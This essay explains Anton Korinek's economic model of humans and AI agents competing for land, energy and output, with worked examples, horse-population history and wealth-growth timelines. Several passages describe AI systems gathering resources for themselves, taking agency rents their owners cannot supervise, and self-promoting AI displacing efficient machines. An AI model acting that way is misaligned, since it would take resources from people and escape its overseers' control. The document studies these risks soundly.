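# Competition for resources between humans and AI: what decides who ends up in control

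## The question and the economics it needs

Economists study how societies divide scarce resources. They usually assume that only humans receive a share. People work, own things and consume, and machines are among the things they own. In talks in 2018 and 2019, the economist Anton Korinek asked what happens once machines behave like participants too. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), he asked, "How shall we think about a potential 'race' between humans and AIAs?" He then asked what forces determine the outcome.

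The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article about Korinek's work, roughly defines an artificially intelligent agent (AIA) as a computer system that senses its surroundings, acts on them without step-by-step instruction and pursues goals. A year earlier, Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) had used the word "race". Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population grows until each member has only just enough to live on. Korinek worried about a Malthusian race between humans and machines, in which machines take a growing share of scarce resources and ordinary people fall below subsistence. He did not think this was inevitable, and in the second part of the Darden article he says that the same technology could in principle make everybody better off.

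### Owning, controlling, absorbing

Korinek opened several of the talks with a thought experiment, found, for example, in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018). An observer from another galaxy arrives on Earth and sees humans and machines interacting. Do the humans control the machines? Or are the humans controlled by the little black boxes they carry around and constantly check, and if so, who controls the boxes? Korinek guessed that the observer would see two types of moderately intelligent organism living in symbiosis.

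Being "in charge" covers several different facts, and an observer can see only some of them from outside. The person who buys a phone owns it, which means the law backs her claim against anyone who takes it. Control, the power to decide how a resource is used, is split among more parties. She decides when to switch the phone on, but the firms behind its software decide much of what it shows her, and they increasingly leave that choice to an algorithm. Absorption is the output that an entity uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself. The phone absorbs electricity and spare parts as its owner absorbs food and housing, and Korinek sees the same economic function in both cases.

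Ownership and control are already partly separate in large companies. Korinek pointed out that corporations absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, while their shareholders have only limited control rights. One practical reason for this separation is that control can follow knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes organisations as processors of information and gives placing decisions where the knowledge is as a key principle of their design. If a firm follows that principle and a model comes to hold the best knowledge of its customers, decisions will tend to move to the model, even if the firm's ownership doesn't change.

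Control can shift from humans to AI by degrees. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, distinguishes stages by what is left for the human to do. With a spreadsheet, the human decides and the machine computes. In credit scoring, the system recommends and a human approves. In algorithmic trading, the human sets an objective and the system makes the decisions. At the furthest stage, the system interprets or sets the objectives itself. Korinek judged in 2026 that economies were moving rapidly from recommendation to delegation. The same person can be the legal owner at every stage, so ownership records are a poor guide to who is in control.

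Absorption is easier to count, at least roughly. For the second quarter of 2018, Korinek divided United States spending, at annual rates, into human absorption (consumption, $13.9 trillion, or 68% of gross domestic product), machine absorption (investment, $3.6 trillion, 18%) and shared absorption (government, $3.5 trillion, 17%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because the country imported more than it exported. Korinek warned that this split severely understates what AI systems absorb, since firms book most of that spending as a running expense, which the accounts leave out of investment. But the split also counts new houses as machine absorption, because they are part of investment, even though they serve people. Still, the figures show that machines can absorb close to a fifth of a country's output without owning any of it.

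### An island with 100 plots

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. Imagine an island with 100 equal plots of land and 100 workers who grow grain. Plots and workers are the island's factors of production, the inputs that it combines to make output. Let the yearly harvest, in tonnes, be the square root of plots times workers:

harvest = √(100 × 100) = 100

One more worker would raise the harvest to about 100.5 tonnes. That extra half tonne is the marginal product of labour. Where employers compete, it is also the wage, because an employer who paid less would lose the worker to a rival and one who paid more would lose money on the hire. So the 100 workers earn 50 tonnes between them, and the other 50 go to the landowners as rent, which is income from an input in fixed supply beyond what is needed to keep it in use. The plots need no upkeep, so everything they earn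 is rent. A factor share is the fraction of total income that one factor receives, and here the labour share is 50%.

Suppose someone invents a machine that does exactly what a worker does and costs a quarter of a tonne a year to run and replace. Korinek made the same kind of assumption in work with Joseph Stiglitz, which adds human and machine labour into one total. Building another machine is profitable as long as it brings in more than its upkeep. But each added machine leaves less land per worker, so the marginal product falls, reaching a quarter of a tonne when there are 400 workers, 100 of them human. By then the harvest has doubled to 200 tonnes and the human wage has halved.

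Suppose instead that the islanders could clear new plots as fast as they build machines. With 400 plots and 400 workers, the harvest is 400 tonnes, the marginal product is still half a tonne and the wage is unchanged. The islanders keep building machines because each one still earns twice its upkeep.

| Tonnes a year, except where noted | No machines | Machines, fixed land | Machines, expandable land |
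|---|---|---|---|
| Plots (number) | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Humans / machines (number) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 300 | 100 / 300 |
| Harvest | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Wage per human | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All human wages | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Earnings of machines | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| Income from land | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Human labour share | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The last two columns differ in whether the factor is reproducible, meaning that people can make more of it. The price of a reproducible factor cannot stay far above the cost of making it, because high prices bring in new supply. Land in fixed supply has no such limit on its price, so whatever makes the island richer ends up raising rent. Korinek and Stiglitz find the same pattern. If machines make labour reproducible and nothing else is scarce, growth has no limit and workers are not necessarily hurt, even though their share of income goes to zero.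 If something like land remains irreproducible, it ultimately earns all the surplus from the new technology, and workers lose.

The labour share is 12.5% in both cases with machines, so an economist who knew only that number could not tell whether wages had halved or held steady, or whether anybody starves. If a person needs 0.4 tonnes a year to live, the wage on the island with fixed land no longer covers it. But if the islanders there own the land and the machines in common, they have 125 tonnes to eat after paying for the machines' upkeep, compared with 100 before the machines came. If outsiders own both, the islanders have 25 tonnes and need 40.

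The strength of these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. On the island, the elasticity between humans and machines is infinite, so the machine's upkeep sets the human wage, whatever humans need. The elasticity between land and labour is exactly one, which is why landowners receive half the harvest in every column.

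If the elasticity between land and labour were one half instead, building more machines would stop being profitable after about 83, and the landowners' share would rise from 50% to about 65%. These figures assume a harvest of 2 × plots × workers ÷ (plots + workers), which has that elasticity and also starts at 100 tonnes. Real economies have no single elasticity between people and machines. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), proposes estimating it separately for different categories of job.

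The table does not show who owns the machines or who is in control, which matters for the observer's puzzle. With fixed land, the machines earn 75 tonnes of grain and use all 75 as upkeep. Korinek noted that such an arrangement could mean either that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". The flows of grain are the same either way, so absorption is not evidence of ownership. Every figure would also be the same if the machines were choosing which plots to sow.

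### Three contests called a race

Economists who write about automation use the word "race" for at least three contests. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) describe a race between the automation of old tasks and the creation of new ones for people. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites them for the possibility that humans stay needed indefinitely. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and capital accumulation, which makes their remaining work more productive. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) describes a Malthusian race, in which two populations compete for resources that neither can increase.

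Korinek's question is about this contest between populations. The outcome of the labour-market races is a wage or a labour share, and the island example showed that either can be a poor guide to who controls the land. These races are also better studied. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024), economists have done important research on AI and labour markets but have examined AI's wider effects on growth, regulation and political institutions in much less detail.

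Races between companies or between states to build the most capable AI are also a separate matter, because the contestants are human organisations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these races as a problem of externalities, in which each contestant favours speed because others bear much of the risk. The outcome may decide who first owns the machines, but not how many resources the machines will absorb or who will control them later.

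Newer work has taken up the idea of two populations. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and survival-driven AI agents as two species competing for finite resources under survival of the fittest, but this only labels the outcome unless we know what makes a contestant fit. The *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) is more specific. It assumes that total resources are fixed and that AI agents use them alongside humans, but also that the number of agents grows linearly. Korinek's question requires explaining that number, because it depends on how much of the resources the agents absorb.

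### What would count as an answer

Korinek listed several candidate forces. Within a system of property rights, they are what AIAs own at the start and how fast they accumulate more, for instance because they are more productive or more patient than humans. Outside that system, they are the extraction of rent through superior intelligence, and brute force. The list is sensible, but it can't be proved wrong. An answer to his question needs a few measurable factors, an account of how they combine (for example, whether great patience makes up for a small endowment, or whether force overrides both), and a testable prediction of who ends up with what.

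The island meets this standard within its narrow limits. The number of plots, the number of people, the upkeep of a machine and the rule for the harvest together determine how many machines there will be and what a human earns. If we also know who owns the land and how much grain people need, we can tell whether they can live. But the parties have no way to bargain, steal, vote or refuse to work.

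Mohseni shows that a model can include some of this and still end in a short condition. Humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI attaches no value to human welfare. The important factor is the AI's independence: the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without human cooperation. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists if, and only if,

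independence < 1 − the larger of two shares,

where one share is what it takes to sustain human labour and institutions, and the other is what makes humans as well off as they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. Then a fifth of them gives people what the whole stock gave them before. If sustaining human labour takes less than a fifth, a mutually beneficial division exists as long as the AI's independence is below 80%. The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, drops out of the condition altogether, which is not what most people would expect.

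If the condition holds, a good division is possible, but whether the parties reach it depends on their bargaining power and on what each can do to the other. An accountant can estimate a machine's upkeep from electricity bills and replacement costs. Independence is harder to measure, because no statistical office publishes a figure for it and an estimate would have to cover mines, power stations and chip factories as well as the software.

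## A model that treats humans and machines alike

Upkeep is the central quantity in the model Korinek built to answer his question. A working paper followed the talks in April 2019, but the equations here come from his slides. The slides give the main result with one line of intuition, and the algebra behind it is short.

### What every entity does

In textbook economics, humans are agents and machines are objects. Humans consume, supply labour and act on their preferences. Machines receive investment, supply capital services and do whatever the technology lets them do. Korinek put the two lists side by side, saw that they match line by line, and replaced them with a single description of what he calls an entity. An entity absorbs output and supplies a factor of production, such as human or machine labour. It behaves as if it had goals. And its numbers change over time according to

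N′ = G(x) × N

where N is the number now, N′ is the number in the next period and x is what each unit absorbs. G is the growth function, the factor by which numbers rise or fall at that level of absorption. Upkeep, written s, is the absorption at which G equals 1 and numbers stay constant.

If a tenth of a firm's ordinary machines wear out each year, next year's stock is 90% of this year's plus whatever the firm buys. So upkeep is 0.1 and G(x) = 0.9 + x, where x is the number of new machines per existing machine.

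Humans are harder to fit into the model, and Korinek offered several versions. In one, population grows at a fixed rate whatever people earn. In another, spending on education and health raises people's abilities rather than their number. In the Malthusian version, population grows at its natural rate as long as people have enough to live on. When they have less, the growth factor is multiplied by the share of subsistence they get. If the natural rate is 2% and people get 90% of subsistence, the population is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918, so it shrinks by about 8% in one period. Korinek described this version as relevant to less developed countries. In rich countries, most people live far above subsistence and don't have more children whenever their income rises. The model's results about human numbers are therefore best read as showing how many people an economy could support, which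 may be far more than it will ever have.

Korinek measures N in efficiency units, so an upgrade that doubles the work a machine does can count as a second machine. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for what AI agents do, deals with the difficulty of telling one agent from another. Korinek avoids this difficulty because his model needs only the machines' total work and total absorption. The legal paper shares his view of upkeep, treating an AI agent's access to resources, such as computing power, as a hard constraint. An agent that does well ends up with more resources, and one that runs out can't pursue its goals.

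Korinek assumes very little when he says an entity has "goals". An observer can describe the entity as maximising its satisfaction from what it absorbs or as maximising its own growth, and Korinek treats the two descriptions as equivalent. He also notes that an entity doesn't need to be conscious to absorb resources. Today a machine's growth function mostly reflects its owner's decisions, since firms buy more of whatever is profitable. Future AI systems might pursue growth themselves. On this point Korinek cites instrumental convergence, the claim of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent entity will try to preserve itself and gather resources whatever its final goal is. But the equations don't depend on that claim, because they are the same whether machines multiply on their own initiative or because firms keep ordering more.

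The model's last equation sets total output equal to what humans absorb plus what machines absorb. That output comes from human labour, machine labour and an irreproducible factor such as land or energy. Because all output goes to one group or the other, machines leave more for humans only if they add more to output than they absorb.

### When machines make room for more people

Korinek's simplest case has one good, which feeds humans and runs machines alike. Output is

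Y = T^a × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1−a)

T is land. Lh and Lm are the numbers of humans and machines, each supplying one unit of labour, and Ah and Am are their productivities. The exponent a is the share of output that landowners earn as rent in a competitive market. Adding human and machine labour together makes them perfect substitutes, as on the island with 100 plots. To keep the algebra short, let T equal 1.

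Humans on their own multiply until output only just covers their upkeep, sh:

sh × Lh = (Ah × Lh)^(1−a)

Dividing both sides by Ah × Lh gives

(Ah × Lh)^(−a) = sh/Ah

Now somebody adds a machine. It raises output by its marginal product, which is

(1−a) × Am × (Ah × Lh)^(−a) = (1−a) × Am × sh/Ah

and it absorbs its upkeep, sm. It leaves something over for additional humans only if the marginal product is larger than sm, which means

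(1−a) × Am/sm > Ah/sh

Each side of this condition includes productivity divided by upkeep, so productivity alone does not decide whether the condition holds. Suppose a is 0.5 and a human's productivity and upkeep are both 1. A machine that does four times a human's work for four times the upkeep fails the condition, because half of 4/4 is 0.5, which is less than 1. A machine that does half a human's work for a tenth of the upkeep meets it, because half of 0.5/0.1 is 2.5.

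The factor (1−a) arises because land is crowded. When the human population is as large as the land can support, the last person to arrive adds less to output than she eats. If a is 0.5, she adds half her upkeep, and the rest comes out of the rent on the land. A machine only slightly more efficient than she is would also use more than it added, so the land would support fewer humans. The land can support more humans only if the machine is more than 1/(1−a) times as efficient per unit of upkeep as a human, which here means more than twice as efficient.

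Let a be 0.5 and let land, human productivity and both upkeeps all equal 1. If we count in millions, the land supports 1 million humans without machines. Then a machine arrives with Am = 4. It is worth building more of them until the marginal product has fallen to the upkeep of 1. If Q stands for total effective labour, Lh + 4Lm, this happens when

0.5 × 4/√Q = 1, so √Q = 2 and Q = 4

Output is √Q, or 2, and in a steady state all of it goes on upkeep. That leaves two equations:

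Lh + 4Lm = 4

Lh + Lm = 2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3Lm = 2, so there are 2/3 of a million machines and 4/3 of a million humans. Korinek calls this human population the human maximum, the largest that the economy can sustain. It is a third larger than before the machines came.

The extra people live mostly on rent. A human's marginal product is now 0.5/√Q, a quarter of what she needs, and rent covers the other three quarters. Before the machines came, wages and rent each covered half. Total rent on the land has doubled from 0.5 to 1, while the wage has halved from 0.5 to 0.25, so a person without land is much worse off even though the economy can support more people. Korinek described the same effect to Newman (2018) in *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?* He said that AI systems that respected human life would still use land and energy, and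 would impoverish humans by raising the price of both.

Better machines strengthen this effect. With Am = 100, the human maximum is about 25 million, and the wage covers 1% of a person's upkeep.

*Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2023) calls labour economically redundant in the strong sense once machines can do every valuable task for less than it costs to keep a human alive. In the one-good model, this happens as soon as Am/sm exceeds Ah/sh, which in the example means a machine productivity above 1. Machines increase the number of humans that the land can support only when their productivity is above 2. Between 1 and 2, human work is already redundant and machines still reduce that number.

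The condition applies to a population that has already grown to the most the land can feed, but it is too strict for one that lives comfortably. On the island, a machine needed 0.25 tonnes a year to do the work of a person, who needed 0.4. The 100 plots could feed at most 625 people, who would produce √(100 × 625) = 250 tonnes, or 0.4 each. At that point another machine would add only 0.2 tonnes, less than its upkeep, so these machines could not have raised the maximum population. But the island had only 100 people, with a tonne each, and the first machine added half a tonne, more than its upkeep. The algebra covers both cases if sh stands for what people actually consume instead of the bare minimum, and it then shows that machines become worth having sooner when people are richer.

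### The absorption frontier

Korinek's absorption frontier (which he still called the dynamic Malthusian frontier in January 2018) shows the combinations of humans and machines an economy can sustain in the long run. The human maximum is one point on this frontier. At every point, the total upkeep of humans and machines equals output.

When machine productivity is low, humans and machines only compete for what the land can yield, so the curve slopes downwards throughout. With Am = 1.5 and everything else as before, it runs from 1 million humans and no machines to 1.5 million machines and no humans. About halfway along, there are 625,000 of each. Near the human end, every two machines added displace one human.

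When machine productivity is high, the curve bulges because the first machines added to an all-human population produce more than they use. Both populations can therefore grow until the number of humans reaches its maximum. Beyond that point, each further machine reduces the number of humans. For Am = 4, the following combinations are steady states. The last column shows the share of land that humans must own for markets to produce that outcome, if wages equal marginal products.

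| Humans (millions) | Machines (millions) | Output | Human wages | Rent that humans receive | Share of land owned by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 56% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Once good machines exist, the economy in the top row is wasteful, because the economy in the second row has more humans and more machines. The efficient frontier therefore starts at the second row. Output keeps rising down the table, so an economist who looked only at total output would judge the bottom row the most successful.

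In the human maximum, machines absorb exactly what they earn, and humans receive their own wages and all the rent. In the third row, there are as many humans as there were before machines, and also 2 million machines. Those machines earn 4/3 by working and absorb 2, so the other 2/3 has to come from rent, which requires the income from four ninths of the land. Each side owns its own labour throughout, so the division of the income from land determines where an economy is on the frontier.

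That income can go to someone else even if the land's registered owner stays the same. Korinek gives machine agency rents as one reason an economy might leave the human maximum. An agency rent is what an agent keeps for itself because the person it works for can't fully supervise it, as when a manager spends profits on a bigger head office. If an AI system made a company spend more on computing power than the owners would have chosen, the owners would still hold the shares, but the economy would be further down the table.

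The frontier shows which outcomes are possible. Which one occurs depends on who receives the income from land, and the model takes that as given. Even so, it is more informative than a model that fixes the machines' share directly. The *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, for instance, holds the human population constant and treats the share of resources that AI uses as a policy choice, set at 5% in the baseline. Korinek's model at least shows what such a share depends on and how many humans and machines it could sustain.

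In the one-good case, at most one side gains from the other's existence. By symmetry, machines would benefit from keeping humans around only if (1−a) × Ah/sh were larger than Am/sm. This would require humans to be much more efficient than machines, whereas humans benefit from machines only if machines are much more efficient. Yet Korinek listed among his findings in August 2018 that humans and AIAs are currently symbiotic. Symbiosis requires humans and machines to be good at different things, as when technicians repair the computers that guide their work. His general model, with many goods and any production function, allows for this. Such differences matter a great deal for whether humans survive in the long run, because perfect substitutes have no use for each other's special skills.

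### An economy without human customers

The bottom row of the table describes an economy with 4 million machines, 4 units of output and no people. Korinek called it a fallacy to think, as many people do at first, that this economy can't work because nobody would be left to buy anything.

Producing 4 units creates 4 units of income. Half goes to machines for their work and half to machines that own the land. They spend all 4 on energy, repairs and replacements, so everything produced is sold. Demand requires a buyer who has an income and a use for the product, and a machine that owns land and needs electricity has both. "Humans won't be needed for it to function," Korinek told the Darden School of Business.

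In a more realistic economy with many goods, bakeries and hospitals would close, and the land, metal and energy they use would go to power stations and chip factories. The economy already devotes a good part of its output to things that no person consumes. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports Philip Trammell's argument that this part could grow without limit, because capital goods keep getting cheaper to produce.

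The objection is partly right. Today's machines own nothing, and firms mostly buy them to produce things that they or their customers eventually sell to people. If people lost their incomes tomorrow and machines gained no claims of their own, many of those sales would disappear, and the data centres that depend on them would close. This shows that machines need purchasing power before an economy can serve them, but not that the purchasing power has to belong to humans.

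Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how machines could gain resources without rebelling, even if human owners have no reason to hand over their land. In their model, profit-maximising firms use AI to automate parts of production, and AI then helps to produce and promote more AI. This feedback allows natural selection, in which machines programmed to distort production in favour of machines can displace machines that produce efficiently. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives the strongest version of the result. It states that if AI systems are not perfectly transparent, self-promoting machines destabilise every efficient outcome, and the only stable competitive equilibrium pushes consumption down to catastrophic levels.

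On the frontier, this is a move from the human maximum towards the machine maximum while humans still own the firms. The result is theoretical, and nobody has observed such a move. But it weakens the idea that competition will keep machines working for people simply because people own them, since competition has that effect only if owners can see what their machines are doing.

### Horses and tractors

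Korinek's first example of one entity replacing another is the horse. Horses absorbed feed, supplied labour and multiplied when they were useful. He cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who wrote in 1983 that humans were bound to lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs in agriculture when tractors came.

According to Albrecht, there were 4.3 million horses in the United States in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, farm horses and mules were down to roughly 3 million. The rise came in the age of steam, when railways carried goods over long distances and horses hauled them to and from the station. While engines could do only some of the work, they made horses more valuable. Numbers fell once engines could also plough fields and pull carts.

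In the model, farmers breed horses as long as one more horse adds more than it costs to feed. Tractors did more work than horses for their upkeep. They also made food and transport so cheap that a horse's unchanged output no longer paid for its maintenance, according to *What about the horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Farmers then stopped replacing their horses, without needing to be hostile to them.

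Whether the same could happen to people is disputed. *What about the horses* argues that it is unlikely. Engines were better than horses at all of a horse's tasks by about the same factor, which made the two nearly perfect substitutes. AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, so humans could specialise in what they do relatively well. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2. People can also use new technology to become more productive, which horses could not do.

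Several readers replied that imperfect substitution offers humans little protection. One compared a horse to an engine with a hundred times its power and ten times its torque. The engine's advantage is larger in power than in torque, but a buyer who needs either will choose the engine. Another pointed out that the usual argument from comparative advantage takes the number of workers as fixed. This reader estimated that raising and training a human worker takes about 20 years and costs about $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes.

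Korinek's law of motion lets the number of machines respond to what they earn. If firms can add machines at the cost of their upkeep, no employer will pay a human more for a task than the upkeep of the machines that would do it. One reader assumed that a human needs 100 watts, and that an AI system needs 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economists. Five watts' worth of AI would then replace an economist who needs 100. She would still have a comparative advantage in economics over programming, but she would earn a twentieth of what she needs to stay alive. The post accepts that wages falling to zero is not the only risk, and mentions critics who expect human labour to be worth something but less than subsistence.

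The figures in watts are hypothetical and leave out most of what people and machines need, such as housing and medicine for people, and factories, cooling and spare parts for machines. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) suggests that energy use could be the main factor in choosing between humans and machines for undemanding work, and that it isn't obvious which is the better choice. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, but most machines use materials that are running out, so their upkeep could rise. In the model, this would raise sm and lower Am/sm, which alone could keep human work competitive in some jobs.

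Albrecht rejects the horse comparison on different grounds. He takes "humans become horses" to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. He considers this implausible because people who save money on automated goods will spend some of it on things like care for the elderly, live performances and surgery. If AI completely takes over 85% of the economy, and human labour accounts for at least 30% of the cost of the rest, labour still receives at least 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

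The arithmetic is correct, but demand can collapse without reaching zero, as it did for horses. About 3 million working animals were left in 1960, roughly a tenth of the peak, although the two counts don't cover quite the same animals. As on the island, labour's share of income doesn't determine whether people can live on their wages. If labour receives 60% of income now, 4.5% of an economy 14 times as large would pay workers slightly more in total than they get today. In Korinek's example with Am = 4, the human labour share is higher, at 17%, but wages cover only a quarter of upkeep.

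The clearest difference between people and horses is that people can own property. If horses had owned farmland, they could have rented it to farmers with tractors and lived on the oats. People at Korinek's human maximum are in that position, because their work is worth little and they live on rent. The fate of horses is therefore a warning for people who have only their labour to sell, but much less so for people who own land or machines.

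### What the count leaves out

A model with one kind of human can't distinguish owners from workers. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the example, but a handful of landlords own all the land and everyone else lives on wages. Without machines, the land supports 250,000 workers, because at that number the wage is exactly 1. The landlords collect a rent of 0.25. When the machines with Am = 4 arrive, their number soon reaches about a million, the wage falls to 0.25, and the workers die out because they can't live on that. The landlords' rent rises to 1. Before and after the machines arrive, humans own everything and no machine absorbs more than it earns.

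Korinek's framework can represent differences among humans because it allows any number of entity types. In his interview with the Darden School of Business, for example, he said that humans who enhance themselves with technology others can't afford would effectively be a separate species of AIA. Landlords and workers could also be separate types. But the simple frontier has only two axes, and its human axis counts a person who owns a thousand plots the same as a labourer who owns none.

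The model also leaves out wellbeing. Its human maximum is the largest number of people who can live at subsistence. The same machines could instead make people better off. If the population stayed at 1 million, it would be worth building 750,000 machines, and each person would have 1.25 units to live on, a quarter more than before. Most people would probably prefer that to a third more people at subsistence, but only the larger population lies on the efficient frontier.

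For machines, the model leaves out consciousness. This doesn't affect its predictions about who will absorb the output, since a machine needs the same electricity whether or not it feels anything. But it does matter when we judge whether an outcome is good. If machines feel nothing, the economy in the bottom row of the table benefits nobody. If they do have experiences, that economy might be worth something, though we can't work out how much from Korinek's equations, which are the same in either case.

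Treating corporations as entities can lead to double counting. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) argues that we already share the world with artificial agents, because a corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. Korinek agrees, and the Darden article calls companies like Google and Facebook the most tangible AIAs of the time, citing the $20 billion that tech companies spent on server farms in 2018. But if we count that spending as absorption by the company and again as absorption by its computers, the total no longer equals output. Korinek's list of agents has the same overlap, since it includes both bees and bee colonies, and both humans and human organs. Anyone using the model has to choose one level and stay with it, and the choice affects the answer. Corporations may already be absorbing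 resources for their own growth if they count as entities, but the same spending looks like humans investing in tools if only people and machines count.

Finally, the frontier consists of resting points, so it doesn't show how long it takes to reach them. The American horse population took about 40 years to fall to a tenth of its peak. A machine population that doubles every year and one that doubles every century can end up at the same point on the frontier, but people would have much more time to buy land or change the law in the second case.

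## Growth rates and accumulation

How long an economy takes to move along Korinek's frontier depends on how fast humans and machines each add to what they hold. Suppose AI systems had wealth of their own, leaving aside whether the law would let them. Call AI-held wealth M and human-held wealth H, and let them grow at yearly rates gm and gh. After t years, the ratio between them is

M/H = (M₀/H₀) × ((1 + gm)/(1 + gh))^t

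where M₀ and H₀ are the starting amounts. The two sides draw level when

t = ln(H₀/M₀) / ln((1 + gm)/(1 + gh))

In a hypothetical case, AI starts with 1% of all wealth, so the ratio of AI to human wealth is 1 to 99. If AI wealth grows by 10% a year and human wealth by 3%, the ratio rises by about 6.8% a year (1.10/1.03 ≈ 1.068), and AI holds half of all wealth after about 70 years. If AI wealth grows by 30% a year instead, this takes about 20 years.

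| AI growth (humans 3%) | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 0.1% to 50% | Years from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 239 | 359 | 114 |
| 10% | 70 | 105 | 33 |
| 30% | 20 | 30 | 9 |

Starting with a tenth as much wealth delays AI's parity with humans by only 35 years at 10% growth and 10 years at 30%, because the time to parity depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio. The gap in growth rates matters much more. AI's share also looks harmless for a long time. In the 10% case, AI holds only about 9% of all wealth after 35 years, which is half the time it takes to reach parity.

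Humans don't become poorer in any of these cases. At 3% a year, their wealth grows almost eightfold over 70 years. Their wealth falls only relative to AI's, which hurts them mainly where both bid for something in fixed supply, such as land.

The calculation depends on the gap in growth rates staying the same for decades, which is a strong assumption. Once AI holds most of the wealth, its wealth grows at close to the rate of the whole economy, and few economies have grown by 10% a year for long.

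### Returns, saving and copies

If an owner lives off her assets, her wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of the return she reinvests. With a 12% return, reinvesting a quarter gives 3% growth and reinvesting five sixths gives 10%. Reinvesting all of it gives only 12%, so she cannot reach 30% just by saving more. Greater saving alone could therefore produce the slower takeover in the table, but the faster one also needs a much higher return.

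The same rule can hold for a whole economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which capital can replace labour. Once capital is plentiful enough in such a model, output is roughly proportional to it, and both grow at the saving rate times output per unit of capital. If a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, saving 20% of output gives 10% annual growth and saving 60% gives 30%, ignoring wear and tear.

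In today's economies, capital depends on workers, which limits the gains from accumulating more of it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate more capital, its return falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. They expect full automation to remove this limit. Part of it would remain if even a few important tasks still needed people.

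Returns also differ between owners. The largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, according to figures from the economist Thomas Piketty that Trammell and Patel cite. Piketty attributes this to their being able to afford better managers and having access to more investments. AI might narrow this difference if everyone with the same budget can buy the same advice. By the same reasoning, an AI that invests brilliantly earns higher returns than humans only if they can't hire an equally good AI.

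Long-run wealth depends on the compound growth rate, which can be far below the average return. Suppose an investment is equally likely to multiply wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 each year. The average gain is 5% a year, but one good year and one bad year together multiply wealth by 0.9, so an owner who stakes everything every year will typically lose about 5% a year. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth each year, the fraction given by a formula called the Kelly rule, she will typically gain about 0.6% a year. Trammell and Patel argue that if people save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. An AI fund that staked more than this fraction would probably fall behind one that followed the rule.

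Cheaper copying raises returns, at least at first. A machine that costs $10,000 to build and earns $3,000 a year after running costs returns 30% a year. If the building cost halves, the return rises to 60%, then falls as owners build more machines and each one earns less. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every running copy needs a chip and electricity, so hardware limits how fast the number of working copies can rise.

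The number of machines can also grow much faster than their owner's wealth. Suppose one robot can turn into 100 robots within a year, while the price of a robot falls by 98.7%. The owner then has 100 times as many robots, but together they are worth only 30% more than the first one was at the start of the year. The hundredfold increase is what matters for Korinek's count of machines, but the owner's ability to outbid others for land depends on the 30% increase in value.

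### Patience and the Ramsey conjecture

Economists measure patience by a discount rate, roughly the lowest yearly return for which someone will put off spending. A person with a discount rate of 5% would give up $100 now for $106 next year, but not for $102.

Frank Ramsey conjectured at the end of his 1928 paper on saving that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In the model's steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wages.

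Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 2% and another has one of 5%. As long as capital returns more than 2%, the patient household saves and adds to the capital stock. More capital per worker lowers the return until it reaches 2%, when the patient household stops adding. The other household would need a 5% return to hold on to its capital, so at 2% it gradually spends what it has and then lives on its wages.

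Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, set out the assumptions in a continuous-time version. A fixed number of households live forever, or behave like families that do. Each has a constant discount rate and foresees all future wages and returns. Markets are competitive, additional capital has diminishing returns, and nobody can go into debt.

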